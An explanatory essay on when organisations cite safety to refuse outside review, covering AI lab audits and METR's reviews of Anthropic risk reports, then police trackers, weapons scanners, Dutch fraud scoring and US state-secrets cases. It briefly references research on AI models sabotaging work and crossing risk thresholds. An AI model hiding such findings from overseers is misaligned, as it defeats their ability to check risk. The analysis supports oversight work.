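# When safety missions are invoked to deflect external oversight of AI

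## What it means to cite safety against outside review

Police forces, intelligence agencies, drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold information from outsiders who want to check it, on the ground that disclosure would harm the people these organizations exist to protect. Some of these refusals prevent harm and others hide bad findings, and outsiders often have trouble telling which without seeing the information. Auditors of AI companies are about to face this problem more often, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

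In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI company (one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) has tested whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checking the company's safety claims asks for the results, and the company replies that they are too dangerous to share.

That reply treats the public and the auditor as the same audience. If the company published everything the model wrote during the test, anyone could read it, including a person who wants the weapon. The auditor has signed a nondisclosure agreement and could read the same pages in a locked room at the company's offices. There is still a real danger that the auditor might talk or that someone might steal the auditor's notes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that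 in May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near-misses. A company could reasonably cite these incidents when it declines to email its results, but they are a much weaker argument against letting an auditor read the results in a locked room. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes arrangements of this kind, in which only part of the audit team sees certain information, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement.

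Confidential review, in which a reviewer sees the withheld information but may publish only part of it, already exists in AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says it instead gives deep access to outside evaluators, people or organizations independent of the company who test its models or examine its safety practices. California took a similar approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers must instead send summaries to a state office in confidence. The law also allows redaction, the removal of specific passages before publication, but Martinez, writing for a law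 review's blog, points out that this right covers only published documents.

If a company shows its results only to an auditor, everyone else has to take the auditor's word. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, objects to this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that if evaluators share only a high-level judgement, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can more easily get away with engaging friendly ones. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. So a company that opens its files to a reviewer bound by confidentiality has answered the complaint that nobody can check it, but it still owes the public a reason for each thing it withholds.

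### Forms of outside review

Outside review is any examination by people the organisation does not control, such as an audit, a test, an investigation, a court order or publication for anyone to check. These forms of review have quite different requirements.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They propose that auditors of an AI company see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope (the questions, dates, systems and documents it may cover). Auditors also need more access when the audit has to remove more doubt. At the lower of the four proposed levels of assurance, auditors rely heavily on what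 the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Auditors primarily need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none.

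Testers need access to the right version of the system itself. A developer may run some dangerous systems only in-house, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, so a tester who can use only the public product may miss the risk. In the invented case, an outside tester would want to ask the biological questions of a version of the model that does not refuse them. Investigators look into something that has already gone wrong, so they need records of the event and access to the people who were there. Auditors and testers usually cannot force an organisation to hand over documents, but a judge can, and in some cases can read them privately before deciding who else may see them.

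A company needs to select carefully what it publishes, because most readers cannot ask it follow-up questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues developed with experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard lists the information that third parties need for a meaningful review. The company in the invented case can therefore publish part of its file and use the list to state, item by item, what it is leaving out and why.

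### Protective reasons, commercial reasons and evasion

A protective reason for withholding something cites harm to the public, to users or patients, or to national security. A commercial reason cites trade secrets, competition or other business interests. Evasion is withholding that serves to avoid unfavourable findings, whether or not those who withhold believe the reason they give. The term describes what the withholding does for the organisation, not a reason anyone gives, so withholding can be evasive even when the stated reason is true.

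Suppose the company's file of biological results has three pages. The first shows the model correcting a step in a laboratory protocol. The second describes how staff prompted and trained the model to get its best performance, methods a competitor could copy. The third shows that the model scored above the level at which the company had promised to add safeguards. The company refuses to release any of the file and cites only the protocol. An auditor who argues about the protocol will lose, because the company is right to withhold that page, and will never get to the score.

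Real refusals mix reasons in much the same way, though mixed reasons alone do not make a refusal evasive. In 2025 Anthropic removed passages from a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. The passages gave technical details of its training methods and data filtering, the differences between successive models, and the progress of its internal research. Anthropic cited two reasons for the removals, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers who had read the full text agreed that the passages fell into those two categories and found the removals justified on balance.

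A later and less clear example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason could be commercial, since those developers are competitors, or protective, if faster progress elsewhere makes AI more dangerous for everyone. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence can't tell how much each motive mattered.

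Lawmakers have not separated safety from commercial reasons for withholding information either. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they remove, justify removing it, and keep the full text for five years. These requirements are useful to later investigators, but they help current readers only as far as the developer says which reason applies to which passage.

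### Four questions to ask of a refusal

Four questions apply to any refusal of this kind, in AI or elsewhere:

1. Is the harm real?
2. Does it explain this refusal?
3. Does the organisation withhold no more than the harm requires?
4. Can anyone independent see what it withholds?

Few people would dispute that disclosing information about biological weapons can cause harm in general. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models to prevent misuse. The company still has to explain what these particular pages would let a reader do that they could not do otherwise.

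A real harm may also have little to do with the refusal at hand. Imagine that the company published a full account of the same test last year, when the model did badly, and withholds everything this year. This looks suspicious, but an honest company might do part of it. A model that fails the test writes harmless nonsense, and a model that passes writes something dangerous, so a careful company would publish the first set of answers and lock up the second. The telling items are those whose danger hardly changes with the result, such as the number of questions and the method of grading. If these vanish in a bad year too, the danger of the answers does not explain it. (The score itself falls somewhere in between, since a high one tells an attacker which model to try.)

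The 2025 sabotage report is a fair example of good practice in withholding information. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew which parts of the text were complete. METR then recommended that Anthropic summarise some of what it had removed about the differences between models, and the company added a description of the evidence it had shared. Anthropic had also asked METR to say whether any redaction was material, meaning that the withheld information would change a reader's conclusion about the risk. METR said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were an estimate of how much more computing had gone into one model and some details of how that model differed from its successor. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold both.

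Independent access to the pages matters more than its place on the list suggests, because harm, explanation and extent all depend on what the pages contain, and a reader who can't see them is mostly guessing. The reviewers' independence is also open to dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which concerns experts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

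### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who faces a refusal can accept a false reason, or can force out something dangerous.

American radiation research is a well-documented case of officials giving a false reason for secrecy. For decades they said they kept Cold War tests secret only to protect national security. In December 1994 a presidential advisory committee released documents that contradicted them, including a 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the atomic bomb programme. Deseret News' *fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the memo's instruction to classify papers on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The experiments at issue included injections of plutonium into patients. As the memo's writer intended, such patients and others with grievances lacked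 papers that could have supported a lawsuit for as long as outsiders accepted the national-security explanation.

The opposite error, forcing the release of dangerous information, is easier to describe than to document. Suppose the auditor in the invented case wins and the company has to publish its file in full. Someone who had been stuck on one step of producing a pathogen now has the model's correction to the protocol. Publication can't be undone, whereas an official can lift secrecy later, as happened with the radiation papers. But a hidden risk can do lasting harm to people before the secrecy is lifted, so an evaluator shouldn't always lean towards secrecy. An evaluator can try to put numbers on the choice, starting from how much more often organisations with bad findings refuse outside review than organisations with good ones. An easier first step is to ask for confidential review,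 which reduces the chance of both errors but requires trusting the reviewer's discretion and computer security.

### Why sincerity does not settle it

An institution can care about safety and still hide the harm it has done, so asking whether the people refusing review really care about safety does not settle the problem. When the Atomic Energy Commission learned of the plutonium injections, it kept them secret, evidently because of public relations and legal liability, but it also issued requirements for future research on human subjects, according to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the committee's history on the US Department of Energy's website. Those requirements suggest concern for future patients, since an agency that wanted only to protect itself had less reason to write them.

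A sincere person can come to cite safety against outside review through ordinary reasoning. They believe that their organisation protects people and that a damaging report would weaken it, so they conclude that keeping the report from outsiders protects people. An employee of an AI company can add that any delay helps a less careful rival. Each step may feel like duty, and colleagues who share the mission are poorly placed to object. Brundage and colleagues cite research on "groupthink", in which members of close-knit teams censor their own doubts and explain warnings away together, and they see outside auditors as a counterweight. Someone can also be right to withhold information without sincerely caring about safety, as when a cynical press officer who cares nothing for biosecurity withholds a working protocol.

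People acting in good faith can also disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen a private version of the report agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't suggest that anyone at Anthropic was insincere. The public learned of the disagreement because someone outside the company had seen the evidence and could discuss it openly.

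### Why compare AI with policing, intelligence and drugs

Police forces, intelligence agencies and drug companies have cited protection as a reason to withhold information for much longer than AI companies have. Courts, inquiries and regulators have since opened some of what they withheld, so the harm they predicted can be compared with what the files contained. These cases are only partly comparable to AI. A drug company generally has to submit trial data to a regulator before it may sell a drug, and police and intelligence agencies answer, at least formally, to courts and legislatures. Outside reviewers' access to AI companies still depends heavily on pledges and contracts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working on the company's premises should see or how they should report it. Drug regulators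 also employ scientists who can reanalyse a trial, whereas most people with the knowledge needed to audit AI work for the companies that develop it. Chiodo argued to Krywko that an AI audit team would need to match the developer's team role for role, and could not audit any role it was unable to match.

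## Police technology: the claim that disclosure helps offenders

Police forces often refuse to explain how their surveillance and screening tools work, or how well they work, arguing that offenders could use the explanation to escape detection. The FBI has made this argument in detail about cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a mobile-phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them and can be located. Bradley Morrison, who ran the FBI's Tracking Technology Unit, said in a 2014 affidavit that disclosing even minor details about the devices could help suspects evade the police.

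The argument is that disclosure reveals a method, offenders adapt to it, the tool stops working, and people get hurt. The first step holds only if the information is new to offenders. Morrison conceded that information about the simulators was already on the internet, but said the FBI had never confirmed it. That reply has some force, since a suspect who finds conflicting accounts online doesn't know which to act on. Morrison also compared each detail to a jigsaw piece that may look harmless but still help someone complete the picture. This is probably true of some details, but it would justify withholding every fact about a device, so it can't help anyone decide which to release.

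The second step holds only if offenders hear about the method and can change their behaviour without giving up more than they are willing to. A man who knows that police track phones can leave his at home, but then he can't call his accomplices. Organised criminals may accept that drawback more readily than someone hiding on a friend's couch.

The third step requires that enough offenders adapt, and that police can't adapt in turn. Morrison warned that disclosure could "completely disarm" police who rely on this kind of surveillance. But if only one suspect in twenty learns to evade a tool, it still works on the other nineteen.

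Even if disclosure stops a tool from working, people get hurt only if police have no other way to prevent the crimes it was used against. Morrison listed terrorism, kidnapping and murder, which are serious enough that even a small loss of effectiveness might matter. But secrecy can also hurt people, for instance when police arrest the wrong person by relying on software that no outsider has checked, so any comparison has to include the harms of both disclosure and secrecy.

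Whether disclosure helps offenders depends largely on what the police disclose. An offender can act on details of how a tool works, where police have put it and what defeats it. Error rates and usage counts usually help offenders much less. Learning that face-matching software often picks out the wrong man does not show a robber how to evade it, but a judge or a city council needs the error rate to decide how far to trust the software.

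### Phone trackers in Baltimore

In August 2011 the chief prosecutor's office in Baltimore signed a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI, as a condition of the city police buying phone trackers. The appeal court opinion *State of Maryland v. Kerron Andrews* (Leahy, 2016) quotes its terms. Police and prosecutors could use the results of a search in court but could not reveal anything else about the equipment without the FBI's written approval, even if a judge ordered them to. If the FBI asked, prosecutors had to seek dismissal of a case rather than disclose the information.

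Local judges encountered this agreement from 2014 onwards. At a hearing that November, Detective John Haley cited it when he refused to answer a defence lawyer's questions about a device. Judge Barry Williams told him, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court" (Gillum and Linderman, 2015, *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy*). Prosecutors withdrew the evidence so that Haley would not have to answer. Two months earlier, Williams had thrown out phone evidence in another case after a sergeant cited unspecified "homeland security" issues when asked why police had stopped the suspect. Documents described in The Century Foundation's *What's Behind the FBI's Obsessive Stingray Secrecy* suggest that police in New York State also dropped cases at the FBI's request to avoid discussing the device in court.

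The number of uses in Baltimore became public in April 2015, when another detective, Emmanuel Cabreja, testified that the department had used such devices about 4,300 times since 2007, or more than 500 times a year. A suspect could conclude from this that police were more likely to track his phone than he had thought, but he would learn nothing about how the device worked. The city's residents could learn more from the figure. Cabreja said that the tracker picks up the identification numbers of other phones on the same network within about a block, and a defence lawyer told Gillum and Linderman that police had therefore probably affected thousands of people without their knowledge. Cabreja also testified that he understood the agreement to require him to withhold evidence from the court even if ordered to produce it, and that he had just ignored a subpoena to bring the device with him.

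Leahy's opinion concerned Kerron Andrews, whom police sought in May 2014 over the shooting of three people. Detectives obtained a court order meant for recording the numbers a phone dials, which judges grant on weaker evidence than a search warrant requires. They then used a tracker called Hailstorm to find his phone inside a house. Andrews was sitting on the couch with the phone in his pocket, and a later search turned up a gun in the cushions. In January 2015 the prosecution told his lawyer it had no information about how police had located him. It did not admit that police had used the tracker until May 2015.

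Haley finally explained the method in court. Police get the phone's identifying number from the phone company and enter it into the device, which then acts as a phone mast. When the phone connects, a display shows its direction, like the hour on a clock face, and its signal strength as a number. Haley added that the device can't make a phone connect while its owner is on a call. A suspect could try to exploit that detail of the method, and Leahy reprinted it in a public opinion.

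The appeal court ruled in March 2016 that police need a warrant to use a tracker unless one of the established exceptions applies. It also found that an agreement this broad obstructs judges, who can't decide whether a search was reasonable without knowing what the device does. The court upheld the exclusion of the gun from the trial. Prosecutors therefore lost evidence because of secrecy, which is the harm the FBI had feared from disclosure. But in *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*, in an opinion by McDonald, Maryland's highest court later allowed tracker evidence obtained under the same kind of order because the officers had reasonably relied on the order.

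The FBI may have thought such losses worthwhile. Morrison pointed out that agents use the same equipment against terrorists and foreign spies, so a detail revealed in a robbery trial could weaken a more important investigation. On that view it is rational to sacrifice a few local cases, though the losses fall on Baltimore. Later agreements suggest that the FBI looked for a way to reduce them. According to records described by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), these agreements required police to confirm a target's location by independent means that they could present at trial. This lets the prosecution proceed without the judge learning about the device.

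The FBI warned in its agreements that disclosure would leave the trackers "essentially useless" for future investigations. Police and federal agencies still have them, still sign nondisclosure agreements about them and sometimes still drop charges rather than explain them, according to This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones*. They would have little reason to protect a useless tool. Some suspects may still have escaped because of what came out in court, but nobody has published a count.

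### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals, and says the scanners use AI to tell weapons from phones and keys. Evolv extends the argument that disclosure helps offenders from methods to how well a product performs. In an open letter, Evolv (2024) accused IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, of releasing sensitive information that could give attackers a "roadmap". The company said its more than 700 customers could see what the scanners can and cannot detect, but that this information was not for the public. Evolv's advisory board, which includes former heads of the Secret Service and the Transportation Security Administration, agreed that performance details should go only to people who need them for official duties.

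IPVM had obtained the full version of a test report that the public could read only in part. NCS⁴, a centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, had arranged the test, and the public version gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. According to IPVM, the full version showed that the scanner detected 92% of micro-compact pistols and 53% of knives, and that it missed some knives every time, although the testers had chosen one of its most sensitive settings. The public version left these results out. Its overall score also obscured the failures, because detecting knives counted the same as a tablet showing a red icon when its connection dropped. The evaluators had recommended "full-transparency to potential customers".

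Evolv replied that it had never asked NCS⁴ to change a score, and that prospective customers could read the private report if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. NCS⁴ said the evaluators had approved every change to their comments, and that the report recorded what they observed and did not validate the product. But Evolv had promoted the results as validation by a "fully independent third party" without disclosing that it had paid for the test, as IPVM reported in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*.

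These results complicate the distinction between method and performance. An attacker could use detection rates for each type of weapon to choose what to carry, and Evolv is right that a list of the knives its scanner never finds would be dangerous to release. The overall figure of 53% is less useful to an attacker, because it doesn't show whether a particular knife will get through. Evolv could have published that figure and shared the list only with customers under a nondisclosure agreement. It might reply that a scanner with a strong reputation deters people from bringing weapons, and that publishing any weakness would reduce this deterrence. But a school that believes the reputation may also post fewer guards at the door.

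In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons. Its complaint describes a school where, in October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After staff raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%, though the agency's summary doesn't specify whether that means half of alarms or half of scans. The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance or test results and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the settlement included no fine or admission of guilt, so the FTC's claims remain allegations. If they are true, Evolv was telling the public that its scanners detected all weapons while citing public safety to withhold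 a test in which the scanners missed nearly half the knives.

The New York police tried the same scanners in the subway for 30 days in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans at 20 stations, they found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.3%. The department released these figures two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from a local news outlet, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024). No attacker could do much with the false-alarm rate, and the police don't appear to have claimed otherwise. They had said only that they were still evaluating the trial. The department's four-sentence statement omitted how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused a search, as ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* noted. Legal Aid, which represents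 poor defendants in the city, called the trial a failure. Finding no guns is weak evidence of failure, because nobody knows whether any of the people scanned had one, but the false alarms are a real drawback.

### The Dutch fraud model

The Dutch state made a similar argument about people who claim benefits. Its SyRI system combined personal data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. When civil-society groups challenged SyRI in court, the state refused to reveal the system's risk indicators even to the judges, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct.

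The Hague District Court (2020) did learn in outline how the scoring worked. Each indicator earned a person points, with more points for rarer indicators, and only a total above a fixed threshold could lead to a flag. The state also gave examples of indicators, which suggest that the risk of gaming varies a great deal. One was a person who claims social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. A cheat who learns of that indicator can avoid it mainly by giving up one of the claims, which is what the state wants. Another example, from the legislative history, was a person who has several lock-up garages and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. A cheat could put the garages in a relative's name and continue the fraud. Indicators like this are easier to game, and they are probably also more likely to flag innocent people, since owning garages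 is legal.

The court accepted that fraud was costly enough to justify some intrusion into private life, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The state said that inspectors had validated the model, but it gave the judges no means of checking the validation. Cheats would have learned very little from validation results such as how often a flag led to proven fraud, while the court could have used them to determine whether its worry that the system might pick people out by poverty or immigrant background was justified. The court was more worried about this because the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it classed as problem districts. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted that the judges were not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked. The government did not appeal, according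 to Privacy First, a Dutch privacy group.

### Facial recognition and licence plates

Defendants have asked for much the same information about facial recognition, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. After a robbery in New Jersey, the state's analysts found no match for a surveillance image. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, who returned a "possible match", according to Biometric Update's *Judges decide cops can’t use black box biometrics systems in criminal case*. The match was Francisco Arteaga, and two store employees then picked him out of a line-up. Arteaga said a friend could have vouched for him, but the friend had died of COVID-19, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

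Arteaga's lawyer requested thirteen items, including the software's name, error rates and source code, the full list of candidates it returned, and any edits the analyst made to the image. Most concern the software's performance or how police ran this search, and only a few, chiefly the source code and the facial measurements the software uses, describe how it works. The trial judge refused the request in 2022. An appeal panel reversed that decision in June 2023, in an opinion by Mawla (2023), and ordered the prosecution to hand over all thirteen items.

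New Jersey's Supreme Court limited that ruling in June 2026, in a murder case. An informant had given police the Instagram name of a man filmed near a fatal shooting, and a search using the man's profile photograph returned Tybear Miles among other possible matches. No witness identified Miles as the shooter. When the trial judge ordered disclosure of the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case, prosecutors produced four pages of search results and a letter reporting that the State Police had no record of any request. One of the two searches had ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, which was clearly useful to his defence but had no evident use for anyone planning a crime.

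In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous court, declined to treat the thirteen items as an automatic checklist. The prosecution must identify the software, its version, its key performance measures, the database and the operator, and must show how police used them, including any edited photographs. It does not yet have to produce the source code. Miles can ask for the code again if he shows a specific need for it, though his lawyer told the court that he didn't know whether it would help.

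This is close to the distinction between performance and method, but the court reached it through different reasoning. Prosecutors had argued that the search was only an investigative lead, which they would not use at trial. An association of police chiefs had given a commercial reason, that the source code was proprietary. Fasciale summarises no argument that disclosure would help offenders. The state's Attorney General even agreed that police should disclose basic facts about how they used the software, such as which image they searched and what matches came back.

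A lawsuit over licence-plate readers seeks both kinds of information. In August 2026 Josh Tewolde, a student in Flint, Michigan, sued Genesee County for records of its roadside cameras, which log every passing car in a searchable database. He wants a map of the cameras, logs of who looked at the data and when, and the scans of his own car, according to *University Student Sues County for Flock Camera Records* (2026) by the Mackinac Center, which represents him. The county has the strongest case for withholding the map, since a burglar could use it to plan a route. The access logs mostly describe what officials did. A log entry from last week might warn a suspect that detectives are looking for his car, but the county could delay releasing recent entries or remove the plate numbers. The scans of a person's own car are harder to classify, because an innocent driver could learn from them how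 closely the county follows him, but a guilty one could also learn whether it can place him near the scene.

### Evidence that offenders adapt

Evolv's letter contains the only specific example in these disputes of an attacker exploiting public information. John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI who sits on the company's advisory board, said that the man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 carried a non-metallic bomb because al-Qaeda had learned through online research that most airport screening could not detect one. Pistole gave no source for the claim about the research. Even if he is right, the weakness he describes is that metal detectors don't detect non-metallic objects, and a plotter would not have needed a performance report to work that out.

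Morrison's affidavit gives no example of a suspect who escaped because of a disclosure, and neither Leahy's opinion nor the part of the Dutch judgment about the state's secrecy describes one. In all these cases, then, the claim that offenders would adapt to a disclosure is a prediction. The police can fairly reply that examples would be scarce even if adaptation were common, because offenders who evade a tool rarely explain how they did it and a department that notices a new trick has good reason to keep quiet. It is also plausible that some suspects change phones or routes when they learn how police find them.

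The same secrecy need not cover old cases, though. Once offenders have learned to defeat a technique and police have abandoned it, describing what happened reveals little. Haley's account of when the Hailstorm fails has been public since March 2016, so the Baltimore department could also use its own records to compare how often the device found its target before and after that date.

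## Intelligence agencies: the claim that only insiders can judge the danger

When police say that disclosure would help offenders, a judge can test the claim a little against ordinary experience. Intelligence agencies' claims are harder to answer, because they say that the danger of releasing a document depends on what foreign spies already know, and that outsiders don't know this. They are partly right. Someone who reads that a report mentions a particular village can't tell that the agency had only one informant there. But if outsiders can't judge the danger, they also can't tell when the agency is citing it to hide a mistake.

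### How agencies decline review

Classification is the most common method in the United States. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets the president, the vice-president, agency heads and officials they appoint classify information if they can describe how its release could damage national security. The president can overrule the others. The director of a small oversight office at the National Archives can order an agency to declassify something, though the agency may appeal to the president. A panel of officials hears some appeals from the public. In July 2026 President Trump said that Pulte, the intelligence chief, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A former official warned that someone careless about the consequences could expose cyber methods and get people killed.

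Anyone who requests a document under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if the agency refuses. The judge may read the document in private and order its release, but judges usually accept an agency's sworn prediction of harm if it sounds plausible, which is known as judicial deference. Congress has also exempted some records from the Act, and for those, judges don't have to consider whether release could still hurt anyone. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*, an appeals court let the National Security Agency (NSA) withhold a nearly 60-year-old report on the USS Liberty, a spy ship that Israeli forces attacked in 1967, under such an exemption.

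An agency can also refuse to say whether a document exists. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked in 1975 for records of the CIA's efforts to suppress news about the ship, the agency would neither confirm nor deny having any. There is a good reason for this kind of response. If an agency said "no" whenever it had nothing, people would take every refusal to answer as a "yes". But the agency itself decides when to respond this way. A judge can overrule it, most readily when officials have already acknowledged the fact in public. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes. The CIA then admitted it had records but continued to withhold them.

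The government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department that controls the evidence must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim, and a judge decides whether to accept it. The more a litigant needs the evidence, the further the judge should probe, but no need is strong enough to defeat the claim once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The privilege sometimes ends a case altogether. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes one such case, a dispute over software patents and copyright. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* reports that the government invoked the privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994. That rise may reflect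 more lawsuits about intelligence work as well as a greater readiness to use the privilege.

### The mosaic argument

Agencies use the mosaic argument to support all of these refusals. They argue that a fact that is harmless alone may reveal something important to a foreign service when combined with others it has collected. This is a more ambitious version of the FBI's comparison of each detail about phone trackers to a jigsaw piece. An agency decides when to make the argument, and only a judge or someone who can overrule the underlying refusal can reject it. Judges seldom feel able to. Aldisert (2005) wrote in *Herring v. United States*, an appeal court opinion, that a court would owe the government some deference because of the "near impossibility" of working out which trivial-looking details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

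People do piece together secrets from public information. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb, largely from published sources and interviews. The government went to court to stop a magazine from printing his article.

An outsider can't produce evidence against the argument. If a critic shows that a document is dull, the agency can agree, since it never said the document was dangerous by itself. To show that the document reveals nothing more when combined with others, the critic would have to see those others, which the agency also keeps secret. The agency can therefore make the argument as well for old and trivial documents as for recent and alarming ones.

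A judge could limit the argument by asking the agency to explain, in private if necessary, what an adversary could conclude from the disputed piece of information and which other pieces the adversary would need. If the agency can't answer, it is guessing about the danger. The judge could also set a date after which the agency must make its case again, because what an adversary could piece together goes out of date as spies retire and equipment becomes obsolete.

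An agency could sometimes test its claim that a document is dangerous by running an experiment. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from open literature, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. An agency could give cleared analysts everything already public, with and without the disputed document, and see whether the document helps them. This would be slow and expensive, and the analysts might lack something that a foreign service has, but the results could show that the agency was wrong about the danger.

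### The crash at Waycross

*Reynolds* began with a B-29 bomber that took off on 6 October 1948 to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen men aboard. The widows of the three civilian engineers who died sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first refused to release the report because its regulations kept such reports internal. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the secretary of the Air Force said for the first time that the plane had been on a secret mission. The service's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would hamper national security, "flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything not classified.

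The judge ordered the government to let him see the report so he could decide whether it contained secrets. The government declined, so he treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeal court agreed with him. In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision without reading the report, with three justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that, since the plane was testing secret electronics, there was a reasonable danger that the report mentioned them, and that the widows had little need of it because they could question the crew. It held that a court that sees such a danger should not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". The widows settled for $170,000.

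In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found a website that sold declassified accident reports and bought this one for $63. According to the Los Angeles Times, she hoped to learn about her father's secret project but found almost nothing about it. She read instead that the pilot had shut down the wrong engine, and that maintenance staff had not installed heat shields meant to stop B-29 engines from catching fire. The investigators had concluded that the plane was unsafe to fly without the work that technical orders required.

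The families took this as proof that the Air Force had lied to the courts to hide its negligence, and in 2003 they sued to reopen the case. *Herring v. United States*, a 2006 Department of Justice brief, argues the opposite. The report named the squadron running the project and disclosed that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The Air Force feared that such details could lead an enemy to Banshee, its project for a pilotless missile. The brief also denies that officials set out to gain a new secrecy power. The government's original Supreme Court brief in *Reynolds* had only a few pages on military secrets. It argued mainly that the government could withhold any information when it thought the public interest required it, partly because airmen speak more freely to investigators whose reports stay internal.

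The trial court dismissed the families' suit, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in 2005. Aldisert explained that the families had to prove fraud on the court, which here meant showing that the sworn statements had no truthful interpretation. The secretary had objected to revealing the plane's mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". If "its" referred to the bomber, the claim covered engine trouble, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way at the time. The judges therefore didn't need to decide whether the report had revealed anything sensitive about the mission. The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

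This ruling does not settle whether the widows should have had the report. The sensitive mission details that the government later listed fit into a single sentence, and the Air Force could have blacked them out. The engines are a better reason for secrecy, because the B-29 was still in service and an enemy could have used a known weakness. But the Department of Justice said it knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified at the time of the trial. The crew's testimony could not fully replace the report either, since men who had parachuted from the plane could describe the fire but might not have known what mechanics had failed to do beforehand.

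The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Supreme Court could have upheld the award or had a judge read the report in private, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book on the case. The judge would have found both the missing heat shields and the few sensitive lines. Withholding the report looks evasive, even if everyone who swore to the danger believed in it, because it kept a finding of negligence from the people suing over it.

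### Three claims that others later checked

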